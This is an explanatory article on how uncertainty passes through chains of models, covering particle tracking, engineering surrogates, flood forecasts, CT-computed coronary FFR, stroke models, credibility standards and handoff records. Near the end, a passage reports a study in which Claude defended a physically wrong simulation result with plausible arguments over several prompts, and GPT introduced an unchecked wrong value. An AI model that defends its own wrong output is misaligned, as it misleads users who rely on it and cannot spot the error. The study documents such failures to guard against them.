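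In *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline*, about half of the second network's uncertainty came from the first network and half was its own. But over 100 passes through the whole chain, the share of particles reconstructed averaged roughly 94% and varied by only about 0.05 percentage points. That share is an average over more than 50,000 particles, so it can be steady even when individual tracks are doubtful. Dropout also would not reveal an error that every version of the network shares. The researchers used a public test dataset and have not yet applied the method to data from the ATLAS experiment, where they intend to use it.

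The second network's scores were also badly calibrated. True connections often got very low scores, and the best cut-off was 0.01 instead of about 0.5. Correcting the scores and choosing new cut-offs raised the reconstructed share only from 94.4% to 94.5%, because the old cut-offs compensated for the faulty scores. Using the corrected network with the old cut-offs would bring back the problem of compensating errors.

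Engineers also train neural networks to replace slow simulations of airflow or car crashes. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for such networks to report uncertainty: a Gaussian process as the last layer, dropout, and an *ensemble* of networks trained separately from different random starting points. It tested them on car aerodynamics, airflow over wing sections and crashes. For cars like those in the training data, all three methods generally reported more uncertainty where the errors were larger. After the researchers rescaled the uncertainty intervals using separate data, the intervals contained the correct value about as often as stated.

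The next stage may need a single total, such as drag, instead of the pressure at each point. Suppose drag is a sum over 10,000 patches of a car's surface, and the network gives each patch a standard deviation of 1 unit. The total has a standard deviation of 100 units if the patch errors are independent and 10,000 if they are perfectly correlated. The patch standard deviations are the same in both cases, so they can't determine the uncertainty in drag. Dropout and ensembles avoid this problem because each run gives a complete pressure field. Engineers can compute one drag value per field, which keeps each run's patch values together, as matched draws did for the tributaries.

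Unfamiliar inputs are harder to deal with. When Tangsali and colleagues trained the Gaussian-process version on cars with sloping backs and tested it on saloons and estates, the reported uncertainty rose around the rear of the car, most of all for the estates. This is the desired behaviour, but they warn that it isn't guaranteed. The network may convert an unfamiliar shape into internal features similar to those of a familiar one, in which case the Gaussian process would not report more uncertainty. An ensemble whose members all learned the same mistake will also report low uncertainty, because their predictions agree closely. In their review *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, Giacomini and Díez (2026) also describe extrapolation and confidence bounds as highly dependent on the problem.

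This matters a lot in design work because a program that searches for the car with the least drag will tend to propose shapes unlike those in the training data, and will favour shapes whose drag the network underestimates. The sensible check is to run the original simulation on the best few candidates.

### Errors that nobody represented

All of these methods carry forward only the uncertainties that somebody put in. A million passes through the river chain would estimate the 10.6% chance of overtopping to within about 0.03 percentage points, but that margin covers only the sampling error in the calculation. If the river model leaves out ice, none of the million computed water levels accounts for it.

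If the Red River forecasters had run 10,000 possible flows through their extended rating curve in 1997, they would have got a smooth distribution of levels centred several feet too low, because every draw would have used the same wrong curve.

Past forecasts can show the size of such errors even when nobody knows the cause. For the wind farms, adding an independent error of 8% at the end of the chain would raise the consultants' stated uncertainty from 7.5% to about 11%, the level Hammond and Simley observed, since $\sqrt{7.5^2 + 8^2} \approx 11$. The forecasters would also have to lower their average prediction by about 7%. This correction doesn't identify the faulty stage, and it applies only to new wind farms that resemble the old ones.

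## From medical scan to treatment decision

Cardiologists use a model chain to help decide whether to widen a patient's narrowed heart artery. The chain estimates the *fractional flow reserve* (FFR), which is the blood pressure beyond the narrowing divided by the pressure before it, while a drug keeps blood flow at its maximum. An FFR of 0.80 means the pressure drops by a fifth across the narrowing. Doctors generally treat 0.80 or lower as a significant restriction and consider a stent (a small tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery.

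To measure FFR directly, a doctor threads a wire with pressure sensors into the artery. The procedure carries a risk of about 6 in 10,000 for stroke and 1 in 10,000 for death (Faulder, Prematunga and colleagues, 2024, *Agreement of Fractional Flow Reserve Estimated by Computed Tomography With Invasively Measured*). Computing FFR from a CT scan avoids the wire, but the result depends on every stage between the scan and the computed value.

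### From the scan to one number

| Stage | Its output | What usually crosses the handoff |
|---|---|---|
| CT scan | An image of the heart's arteries | One image |
| Segmentation | The outline of the channel that blood flows through | One outline |
| 3D geometry | A computer model of the arteries | One shape |
| Flow and resistance | Total flow, each branch's share, and the drug's effect on the small vessels | Formulas and population averages, treated as exact |
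| Flow solver | Blood pressure along each artery | One pressure at each point |
| Comparison with 0.80 | Significant or not significant | One answer |

The fourth stage is necessary because the scan does not show the heart's smallest vessels, which provide most of the resistance to flow. Modellers usually divide the flow among the branches with a formula based on their diameters (Menon, Zanoni and colleagues, 2024, *Personalized and uncertainty-aware coronary hemodynamics simulations*). An error in the outline can therefore affect the result in two ways, through the shape of the narrowing and through the branch's share of the flow.

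Blood passes through the narrowing, with resistance $R_s$, and then through the small vessels, with resistance $R_m$. The same flow goes through both, so the pressure divides in proportion to the resistances. Ignoring the low pressure in the veins,

$$\text{FFR} = \frac{R_m}{R_m + R_s} = \frac{1}{1 + R_s/R_m} .$$

$R_s$ comes from the scan and $R_m$ from assumptions. In smooth flow, $R_s$ is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the radius. Suppose the scan shows a radius of 1 mm at the narrowest part of an artery, and the computed FFR is 0.83. If the true radius is 0.9 mm, $R_s$ is 52% higher and the FFR is 0.76. If it is 1.1 mm, the FFR is 0.88. CT scans of the heart's arteries resolve detail down to about 0.5 mm, according to Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Coronary Risk*, so an error of 0.1 mm in the radius is easy to make.

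The resistance of the small vessels matters as much. In Menon and colleagues' simulations, the drug lowers it to 24% of its resting value. If a patient's resistance instead falls to 18%, a computed fractional flow reserve of 0.83 would correspond to a true value of 0.79.

Some developers calibrate these assumptions on patients whose FFR they already know. *Diagnostic Performance of CT FFR With a New Parameter Optimized Computational Fluid Dynamics Algorithm* (2022) describes a Chinese program whose developers chose the flow parameters that minimised the difference between computed and known FFR, then fixed them for every patient in a new trial. These parameters are plug-in values, and they can absorb errors from an earlier stage, as a riverbed roughness tuned on computed flows can. For example, a small-vessel resistance set too high can make up for arteries drawn too narrow.

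### A computed value of 0.83

Suppose a patient's reported value is 0.83. According to the review *Fractional Flow Reserve from Coronary CT* (2025), patients above 0.80 can generally take medicine and avoid an invasive angiogram (an X-ray of the arteries taken through a catheter). The review recommends individual judgement for values from 0.75 to 0.80. This grey zone includes no values above 0.80, although 0.82 is as close to the cut-off as 0.78 is.

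If the only error is the flow solver's, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the cut-off is three standard deviations away. Assuming normal errors centred on zero, the chance that the true FFR is below 0.80 is about 0.1%. Now add independent errors of 0.035 from the geometry and 0.035 from the small vessels. The total standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.035^2 + 0.035^2} \approx 0.05,$$

the cut-off is only 0.6 standard deviations away, and the chance is about 27%.

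Whether this changes the decision depends on how harmful each mistake is. If missing a significant narrowing is ten times as bad as an unnecessary angiogram, the patient should have the angiogram whenever the chance of a significant narrowing exceeds 1 in 11, or 9%. On that rule, the patient stays on medicine if only the solver's error is counted, but has the angiogram if the full uncertainty is counted. If a miss is only twice as bad, the threshold is 33% and the patient stays on medicine either way. The lower ratio may be more realistic for narrowings just below the cut-off, since the benefit of treating them is disputed.

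### Which stage contributes the most uncertainty

Researchers who carried uncertainty through the chain disagree about its main source. *Uncertainty quantification in coronary blood flow simulations* (2016) used one idealised narrowing and one patient's arteries. The artery's smallest diameter had the largest effect, followed by the small vessels' resistance, the blood's viscosity and the length of the narrowing. Near 0.80, the uncertainty from the diameter was only slightly larger than that of a wire measurement.

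Fossan, Sturdy and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis for computational FFR estimation*, studied 13 patients with 24 pressure-wire measurements of fractional flow reserve (FFR). The largest source of uncertainty in the predicted FFR was how far the drug given to increase blood flow reduces the small vessels' resistance. The radius of the narrowing came second and mattered more in severe cases. Holding the flow inputs fixed made the prediction intervals much narrower, especially for FFR between 0.7 and 0.9. Replacing the full 3D solver with a much simpler one changed the result by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03, which was small compared with the uncertainty from the inputs.

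The rankings differ partly because researchers assume different ranges for the inputs. Fossan and colleagues let the drug's effect vary about as widely as it does across the population, and the radius by up to 0.1 mm. A laboratory with blurrier scans, or with a way to measure the patient's own flow, could find the opposite order.

The largest of these studies, *Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis for Non‐invasive Model‐Based Instantaneous Wave‐Free Ratio* (Dalmaso, Fossan and colleagues, 2025), covered 52 patients and 81 measurements of a related index that doctors take at rest, without the drug. Geometry and flow were again the main sources of uncertainty. The difference between computed and measured values had a standard deviation of 0.10.

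The size of the geometry error depends on who or what draws the outline. *Medical Image-Based Computational Fluid Dynamics and Fluid-Structure Interaction Analysis in Vascular Diseases* (2022) describes a test in which 26 groups outlined the same five bulges in brain arteries. The differences between their outlines changed the computed friction on the vessel wall by 28–51%. *Physics-Informed Hemodynamic Modeling for Data-Free Prediction and Sparse-Data Assimilation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer program that still needs people to outline the arteries by hand, on angiograms instead of CT scans. The program classified 30 of 32 patients correctly, but with so few patients its true accuracy could be from about 79% to 99%.

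Carrying every uncertainty through the chain is still rare. Menon and colleagues came close for one patient. They measured blood flow through the patient's heart muscle with a special CT scan, added random errors of 20% to the measured flow, fitted a distribution for the resistance of each branch, and passed that distribution on to the flow simulations. One 3D simulation took about seven hours on 96 processors, so they combined a few 3D simulations with many runs of a fast simplified model. They still used a single shape for the arteries and fixed 36 other parameters at their best estimates. They also chose the sizes of the random errors from experience, because nobody had repeated the scans.

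### Accuracy near the cut-off

Comparing computed FFR with wire-measured FFR tests all the stages together. Faulder and colleagues combined 43 studies with 5,236 patients and read 5,883 pairs of values from the published graphs. The computed values were 0.01 too low on average, but 95% of the differences lay between −0.23 and 0.21. That range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.11, much larger than the 0.02 that Fossan and colleagues give for repeated wire measurements.

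The computed value fell on the correct side of 0.80 in 82% of vessels. Accuracy was lowest, at 67%, for computed values around 0.78. It exceeded 80% only for values above 0.85 or below 0.64, and was above 90% for values over 0.90 or under 0.49. A computed value of 0.83 was therefore wrong between 20% and 33% of the time, which is consistent with the 27% in the example. The scatter was larger in severely narrowed arteries, so a standard deviation of 0.11 overstates the error at 0.83. Faulder and colleagues also warn that many of the researchers had ties to the companies whose software they tested.

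A program's measured overall accuracy depends heavily on which patients a study includes. *Invasive validation of novel 1D models for computation of coronary fractional flow reserve* (2025) notes that accuracy approaches 100% far from the cut-off, so a study with few borderline cases can make a program look more accurate than it is.

Newer studies report good results near 0.80, but a bias toward low values can inflate them. *Comparative diagnostic performance and stability of deep learning- and CFD-based CT-FFR* (2026) tested two programs on 162 vessels with a wire measurement between 0.75 and 0.80. The program that solves the flow equations correctly classified 85% of them as significant, and the deep-learning program 86%, but both gave values that were 0.08 to 0.09 too low on average. Without that bias, and with the same scatter, the flow-equation program would have been right only about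 60% of the time. If the bias is the same just above the cut-off, that program would give a healthy vessel with an FFR of 0.85 a value of about 0.77 on average, and would call it significant about 63% of the time. The 162 vessels can't reveal such false positives because all of them were truly significant.

*Artificial Intelligence-Derived Fractional Flow Reserve in Routine Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that its program placed 91% of 151 lesions between 0.75 and 0.85, and 95% of the others, on the correct side of the 0.80 treatment threshold. The program had almost no average bias, but its differences from the wire measurement had a standard deviation of 0.08. Normally distributed errors of that size would put only about 63% of the borderline lesions on the correct side. The program's errors must therefore mostly have pushed values away from 0.80 in the correct direction. That is unusual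 for measurement errors, so the result is worth repeating in other hospitals.

Computed FFR is still more informative than the scan alone. In DISCOVER-FLOW, an early trial with 103 patients, it classified 84% of vessels correctly, compared with 59% for the degree of narrowing seen on the scan, according to the review *FFR-CT* (2026).

### A stroke model with almost no spread in its result

Uncertainty in flow matters a great deal in the heart chain, but Miller, van der Kolk and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Coupled 1D Arterial Blood Flow and 3D Tissue Perfusion*, found that it matters little in a chain for strokes caused by a blocked artery. The first model computes blood flow along the arteries from the heart to the surface of the brain, treating each artery as a one-dimensional line. Its flows then enter a 3D model of *perfusion*, the supply of blood to the tissue.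 Researchers intend to use the chain in virtual clinical trials, which test treatments on simulated patients.

Miller and colleagues ran the chain 3,000 times for one virtual patient with a complete blockage in a main artery on the right side of the brain. They varied heart rate, the volume pumped per beat, and the viscosity and density of the blood, using ranges from population studies. The final output was the volume of tissue whose blood supply falls by at least 70%, an estimate of how much tissue would die if the stroke were not treated.

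The flows passed to the perfusion model had a standard deviation of about 19%, similar to that of the inputs. The volume of dead tissue was 268.3 mL with a standard deviation of 0.5 mL, or 0.2%.

The definition of dead tissue explains much of this. Tissue that only the blocked artery supplies loses nearly all its blood, whether it was getting 10 units or 12. Flow in the other arteries changes by about 7%, far less than the 70% threshold. A stronger or weaker heartbeat therefore changes the flow before and after the blockage in nearly the same proportion, so only tissue at the edge of the affected region can cross the threshold.

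Miller and colleagues conclude that a large uncertainty in one model doesn't imply a large uncertainty in the whole chain. They are right, and this is a good reason to propagate uncertainty instead of guessing. But the 0.5 mL figure assumes a clot that lets no blood through, no detours through neighbouring arteries, and the same brain shape in every run. Real patients with the same blockage can differ in all these respects. Miller and colleagues say that such simplifications probably explain the small spread, and they expect a model of how tissue dies to widen it.

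### What regulators ask for

Miller and colleagues also expected uncertainty analysis to be critical in showing that such models are credible under ASME's V&V 40, a 2018 standard for models used with medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance in 2023, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, which follows the same principle that riskier uses of a model should have stronger evidence behind them. The risk depends on *model influence*, which is how much the model counts in a decision compared with other evidence, and *decision consequence*, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

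How much computed FFR influences treatment depends on the result. A patient with a low value usually goes on to an angiogram, where a doctor can check the value with a pressure wire. A patient with a value of 0.83 may have no further test, in which case nothing would reveal an error.

Neither V&V 40 nor the FDA's recommendations require developers to carry uncertainty through every stage. V&V 40 lists the aspects of a model that developers should assess, such as its code, inputs and agreement with experiments, and gives example levels of rigour for each. For uncertain inputs, the levels run from not identifying the uncertainties to propagating all of them to the result. Developers choose a level and justify it by the risk. The FDA's recommendations are not binding, and they list uncertainty analysis as one of eight categories of evidence, alongside laboratory tests and comparisons with patients.

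How an assessment treats segmentation error also depends on where the developer says the model begins. If it begins with the 3D geometry, the outline is an input, and a thorough assessment would propagate its uncertainty. If it begins with the scan, segmentation is a step inside the model, and comparing the final FFR with wire measurements covers its error together with that of the other steps.

Such a comparison gives the average error over many patients. It doesn't distinguish a patient with a sharp scan from one whose heart moved during the scan. Both reports may list 0.83, but the second value is much less certain. Propagating the uncertainty in each patient's outline would show the difference.

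### Trials of the whole chain

Defenders of computed FFR can reply that randomised trials directly test its effect on health, which is what patients care about. A trial tests the whole chain, including the doctor's decision, so it covers errors that nobody thought to model.

The FUSION trial assigned 528 Dutch patients with a narrowing of 50–90% to computed FFR or usual care. The American College of Cardiology's *JACC Studies at ESC Congress 2026 Examine FFRct, Plaque Volume and EAT* (2026) reports that after 90 days, 18% of the FFR group and 33% of the usual-care group had undergone an angiogram that found no obstructive disease. After a year, 20% of each group had received a stent or bypass, according to AJMC's *FFRCT Helps Cut Unnecessary Heart Angiograms by 44%* (2026). Heart attacks and other serious events were about equally common in the two groups. For a hospital deciding whether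 to offer the test, these results are better evidence than any calculation of the test's uncertainty.

But the trial was too small to detect a difference in serious events, which were rare. Doctors could also overrule the computed value, so the good result may partly reflect their corrections. A larger study, *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes and the health system* (2025), found no difference in deaths among 90,553 patients at 27 hospitals. But only 7,863 of them had a computed FFR, so harm to that group could be hard to see in the total. The study was also observational.

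The trials with the most patients concern FFR computed from angiograms, which has a similar chain. *Angiography-derived versus wire-based fractional flow reserve for guiding coronary revascularization* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined four trials with 6,542 patients. Deaths, heart attacks and repeat procedures together were 7% more common with the computed value than with the wire, but the uncertainty range was from 9% fewer to 27% more. Patients in the computed group were 24% more likely to receive a stent. A program that gives slightly low values would have this effect, although the trials don't establish the cause.

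The results also differed between programs. Trials of two programs showed they were no worse than the wire, but a trial of a third failed to show this. A trial therefore provides evidence about the program it used, in patients like those it enrolled. If a company later replaces its segmentation software, a new trial could take years. The company can more quickly run the new version on stored scans from patients who also had a wire measurement. This would show whether accuracy for values near 0.80 has changed, but not whether patients do better.

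## How conditions and uncertainties are recorded and passed on

The upstream team often knows, or could find out, how uncertain its result is and under what conditions it holds, but for ordinary organisational reasons this information doesn't reach the next team.

### Where the information gets lost

File formats are the simplest cause of lost uncertainty. Suppose the runoff team knows that its peak flow of 200 cubic metres per second has a standard deviation of 55. The river model's input file accepts only one number for peak flow. The team can put the 55 in a comment line or an email, but the program will not read either.

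When separate organisations own the stages, the runoff team is responsible for the flow and the river team for the level, but nobody is responsible for the handoff between them. If the contract says "deliver the peak flow at the bridge", a single figure such as 200 fulfils it, and a week spent estimating the error is unpaid work. A team that reports a wide range may also look less competent than a rival that reports one figure.

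Deadlines affect the last team most, because it can't start until the others finish. With two days left, it will probably run its model once instead of 1,000 times. Late changes make this worse. Hagel, Mäkelburg and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Design Decisions through Probabilistic Uncertainty Quantification and Consistent Merging*, describe the design of a car brake in which the uncertain dimensions are spread across several teams' models and only partly shared between the teams. Whenever one dimension changes, the other engineers have to work out the consequences again by hand. Amiri (2026), in *Trans-Domain Digital Twin*, finds a similar gap in linked *digital twins* (simulations updated with live data to match real equipment), which lack a shared record that aligns time, units, context and uncertainty.

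Summaries remove most of the conditions and uncertainties that are still recorded. The runoff team's full report might give a peak of 200, plus or minus 55, if 50 mm of rain falls on ground as wet as in the calibration floods. Its summary page gives "about 200", and the river team gives the town a figure of 3.2 m. Each writer made a reasonable cut and could assume that anyone who needed the conditions would look them up. The Columbia engineers' 40-minute briefing shrank to three minutes in much the same way.

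### What a complete handoff record holds

Here is what the runoff team could send instead of "200":

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Peak flow at the town bridge, cubic metres per second |
| Value | 200 |
| Distribution or interval | Normal, standard deviation 55 (45 from the rain forecast, 32 from the runoff model), with 1,000 draws attached |
| Assumed scenario | One storm averaging 50 mm, no ice on the river |
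| Calibrated range | Peak flows of 100 to 400, wet springs only |
| Data used | Gauge records of ten named floods |
| Correlation with other outputs | Uses the same rain forecast as the neighbouring tributary, with draws in the same order |
| Known omissions | Frozen ground |
| Version | Model version and date of the run |

The list of draws is the most useful item because the river team can run its model directly on the draws, paired with those from the neighbouring tributary. The list of floods shows which floods the river team can't use as an independent test of the whole chain.

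The receiving team also needs its own model's calibrated range, and should compare it with the whole distribution of the incoming value. If the river model's calibration data stop at a flow of 400 and the runoff team sends 350, that value passes a range check. But if its standard deviation is 55, about 18% of draws from the distribution are above 400.

A complete record can still be wrong. The wind-farm consultants recorded their uncertainty but underestimated it. Because they had written it down, Hammond and Simley could compare it with what the farms produced.

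### Scoring where an input came from

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) requires much of this. NASA issued the first version after the Columbia accident, and the current one has 43 requirements. Teams must record the units of every input and output, the model's limits, and the sources of its inputs. If they use a model outside its validated range, they must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and the likely effect. Under this rule, the Crater results would have needed a warning that the debris had 640 times the volume of the largest test piece. Anyone who reports a result must describe its uncertainty in numbers or words, or state that no estimate exists.

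Teams also score eleven factors from 0 to 4, five for how they developed the model and six for how they used it. One of the six is *input pedigree*, the record of where the input data came from and what was done to them before they reached the model. Suppose the river model has one significant input, a flow of 200 from an uncalibrated runoff model, and the value arrived by email with no stated error.

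| Level | What NASA requires | Does the flow qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All inputs fully traceable to the real system, with acceptable accuracy, precision and uncertainty | No, it comes from a model |
| 3 | All inputs traceable to a sufficiently representative reference, and the significant ones acceptable | No, nobody has compared the runoff model with real floods |
| 2 | Most inputs traceable to formal documents, and all uncertainties at least estimated | No, there is only an email |
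| 1 | Some inputs traceable to informal documents, and the sources of all significant inputs known | Yes |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | |

The flow scores 1. None of the levels covers inputs computed by another model, so the river team has to work out how the levels apply. The runoff team could raise the score to 2 by writing a formal report that explains its method and estimates the error at, say, 50%. The flow would be no more accurate, but the river team would have an error estimate to propagate. A score of 3 would require somebody to compare the runoff model with recorded floods and find it good enough.

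A separate factor covers how well the team has characterised the uncertainty of its results. Level 3 requires numerical estimates after propagating "all known sources of uncertainty". A river team that received only "200" may not know how uncertain the flow is, so it could propagate its own model's errors, leave out the largest source and still claim a 3. To see the problem, a manager would have to notice the score of 1 for input pedigree beside it.

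Sandia's older scoring method, set out in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007), rates a simulation effort's geometry, physics, two kinds of verification, validation, and treatment of uncertainty, each on four levels. None of these six elements is devoted to where inputs come from, so an upstream model would come up mainly under uncertainty. Pilch (2006) tied the expected rigour to the user's tolerance for risk, with early scoping studies needing the least and decisions based on simulation the most. This can cause problems when results are passed on, because a flow computed for a scoping study can end up in the design of a flood wall, and the designer can't tell from the number alone how rigorously it was computed.

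ASME supplies shared vocabulary through a 2022 terminology standard and a solid mechanics standard whose latest edition dates from 2019. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module, distinguishes *code verification*, which checks that a program implements its equations correctly, from *solution verification*, which estimates the numerical error in a particular result. A runoff team that calls its model "verified" may have done only code verification, so its computed flow could still contain a large grid error. Neither kind of verification checks inputs such as rainfall, which can be wrong even when the program solves its equations perfectly.

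### How far engineers follow the standards

NASA's standard is binding only where a programme or contract calls for it, and projects can change its requirements with approval. Under NASA guidance that draws on its experience with commercial providers, contractors may submit their own simulation standard as an equivalent. The standard sets no minimum score. Each project sets its own thresholds and reports where it falls short, much as medical device developers choose their own level of rigour under V&V 40. NASA (2026) has since issued a new edition of the accompanying handbook, with sections on pedigree and on "models of models".

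Hills, Witkowski and colleagues report in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model* that Sandia has used its maturity model mainly for nuclear weapons simulations. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many projects keep such scores, or a test of whether high-scoring models predict better.

The main objection to the scores is that people can use them in place of estimates. Two flows might both score 2 for input pedigree, one uncertain by 5 cubic metres per second and the other by 100. At the bridge, those become uncertainties of 5 cm and a metre in the water level. An engineer can't put a score into the variance formula for a chain or compare it with the height of a town's wall.

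The developers of the maturity model did not intend it to replace estimates. Sandia National Laboratories (2007) states that the maturity model does not assess whether predictions are accurate enough for their purpose, and Swiler and Knupp (2010) write in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* that a discussion of the evidence must accompany it. The software vendor ESRD similarly contrasts reports on a model's credibility with actual reliability in *Trustworthiness in Simulation*.

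Scores are useful where no estimate of the uncertainty exists. A manager who sees a 1 for input pedigree knows to ask about the inputs, whereas an error bar that omits the flow's uncertainty doesn't show that anything is missing. Scores become a problem when a project sets a threshold of 2 and the team writes the report needed to reach it, but nobody asks how large the error is.

### Passing uncertainty on automatically

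A record that people fill in by hand goes out of date whenever an upstream number changes. Hagel and colleagues have built software that updates the record automatically. An engineer attaches a probability distribution, or a list of measurements, to the dimension where the uncertainty arises. Rules already link that dimension across the written specification, the 3D design and the simulation models. The software follows these links to calculate the distribution of every quantity that depends on that dimension, using exact formulas where possible or random sampling where no exact formula exists.

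In their example, the opening in a brake's caliper must fit a 30 mm disc, an 8 mm friction pad and a 2 mm steel backing plate, which total 40 mm. If each thickness has a standard deviation of 1 mm, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ mm. With a 42 mm opening, the plug-in values leave 2 mm to spare, but about 12% of the assemblies would not fit. The software also calculates each part's share of the variance, so engineers can see which one to make more precisely.

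Hagel and colleagues tested six versions of the brake and one software system whose calculation involved multiplication and division. The software's results matched formulas derived by hand in all seven scenarios. Combining several uncertainties took up to about 190 times as long as passing on a note without numbers, but at most about 2.3 seconds.

The test was easy in some respects. In the scenarios that used random draws, the average could be off by 2 mm and still count as a match, although 10,000 draws should get it right to within about 0.02 mm. The brake scenarios only add their inputs, and none of those inputs are correlated. If one badly adjusted gauge had measured all three parts and caused all of the uncertainty, the standard deviation of the total would be 3 mm instead of 1.73 mm. The paper also contains the kind of mismatch the software should prevent. For two of the sampled brake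 scenarios, it lists inputs with standard deviations of 0.1 mm and a total with a standard deviation of 1.73 mm, but such inputs would give 0.17 mm.

### Simulations that language models assemble

Some researchers now ask a language model to write a simulation's equations and input files. This adds a handoff where the model can fill in a value without anyone knowing where it came from.

In *False Summit and Silent Drift*, Chiang and He (2026) studied what happens when the user can't spot the mistakes. The lead researcher had trained in electrical engineering and had never used the simulation software or studied the process, which grows graphene (a one-atom layer of carbon) on copper foil in a hot tube of methane and other gases. The researcher worked with two AI assistants, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. When the researcher asked for the whole simulation at once, it never ran to a solution.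 Building it in six steps worked, starting with temperature alone and ending with the full chemistry. The result of each step had to pass a numerical test before the next step could begin.

At the third step, GPT set the speed of the gas at the inlet to 14.6 m/s instead of the correct 3.45 m/s. The test for that step required the speed at the centre of the tube to be twice the speed at the inlet, so the wrong value passed, as the correct one would have. The researcher did not find the error until the sixth step, thirteen prompts after GPT had introduced it.

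Chiang and He don't explain the wrong figure, but it equals the correct speed multiplied by 1,273/300, the ratio of the furnace temperature to the inlet temperature in kelvin. Gas expands in proportion to its temperature, so 14.6 m/s would be about right for the hot part of an empty tube. If the figure was calculated this way, it was correct for the hot gas, but that condition was lost.

They call this kind of error *silent drift*, meaning an unchecked value that passes from step to step. A *false summit* is a simulation that runs and looks plausible but contains the wrong physics. In one such simulation, a formula that ignored the expansion of the gas made 73% of the methane disappear, and the loss looked like real chemistry. In another, graphene covered the foil about 200 times too fast. When the researcher questioned this result, Claude defended it over successive prompts with plausible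 physical arguments.

They sorted the failures into eight categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Geometry | The copper foil was missing |
| Missing physics | Nothing slowed the growth as the foil filled up |
| Unsuitable software component | A component could not accept a gas density |
| Wrong form of equation | A formula for constant density, used for a gas that expands fourfold |
| Units and parameters | The inlet speed |
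| Numerical instability | Graphene covered more than 100% of the foil |
| Broken links between parts | The chemistry used a fixed methane level instead of the computed one |
| Defence of a wrong result | Claude's arguments for the fast growth |

The fixed methane level is a plug-in value in the most literal sense.

Chiang and He recommend setting a numerical test before each step and checking it with a calculation that doesn't involve the assistant. For the inlet speed, the calculation uses the flow rate, pressure, temperature and width of the tube. For the methane, it means switching off the chemistry and confirming that the level stays constant to within 0.01%. They also advise giving the assistant a few published constraints as direct instructions. With such instructions, GPT needed 2 prompts for the last step instead of 23, and Claude needed 4 instead of 11, though some errors remained,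 including the fast growth. This is one researcher's experience with one simulation, and Chiang and He report no trial of the improved tests on another.

A November 2026 study from Stanford puts more of the work into ordinary code. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, had a language model set up simulations of carbon dioxide stored underground. Before each run, the workflow checks that the input file is valid, that its values are physically possible and that they match the request. After the run, it checks for conservation of mass and other physical requirements, and compares the results with the request again. The researchers made 80 attempts at two problems, 20 with each version of the workflow:

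| Version | Valid input files | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation and examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With automatic correction of the file's structure as well | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With starting conditions and well settings calculated by fixed rules as well | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The language model could write a valid file once it had examples, but it did not get the physical set-up right until code calculated the pressures. With 20 successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as low as 84%. It could be lower on new problems, because the researchers developed the rules using the same two problems.

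They also show why checks on the physics aren't enough. One request was to inject 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for four years, then stop and monitor for six. The generated files injected 5 or 10 kg per second and did not stop. At 10 kg per second for the full ten years, the simulation would store 12.5 times the requested amount. The mass check passed because the amount stored matched the amount injected. Like the gas speed test, it compared the simulation only with itself. In another test, the researchers gave the sealing rock above the store the permeability of the storage rock and skipped the input checks. The run finished and passed every physics check.

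The workflow accepts a single run that matches the request and attaches no uncertainty to it. It logs the default values that its fixed rules supply, but not where the language model's values came from. On NASA's scale, a significant input without a known source would not reach level 1. Taverniers and colleagues list recording each value's origin as the first priority for future work.
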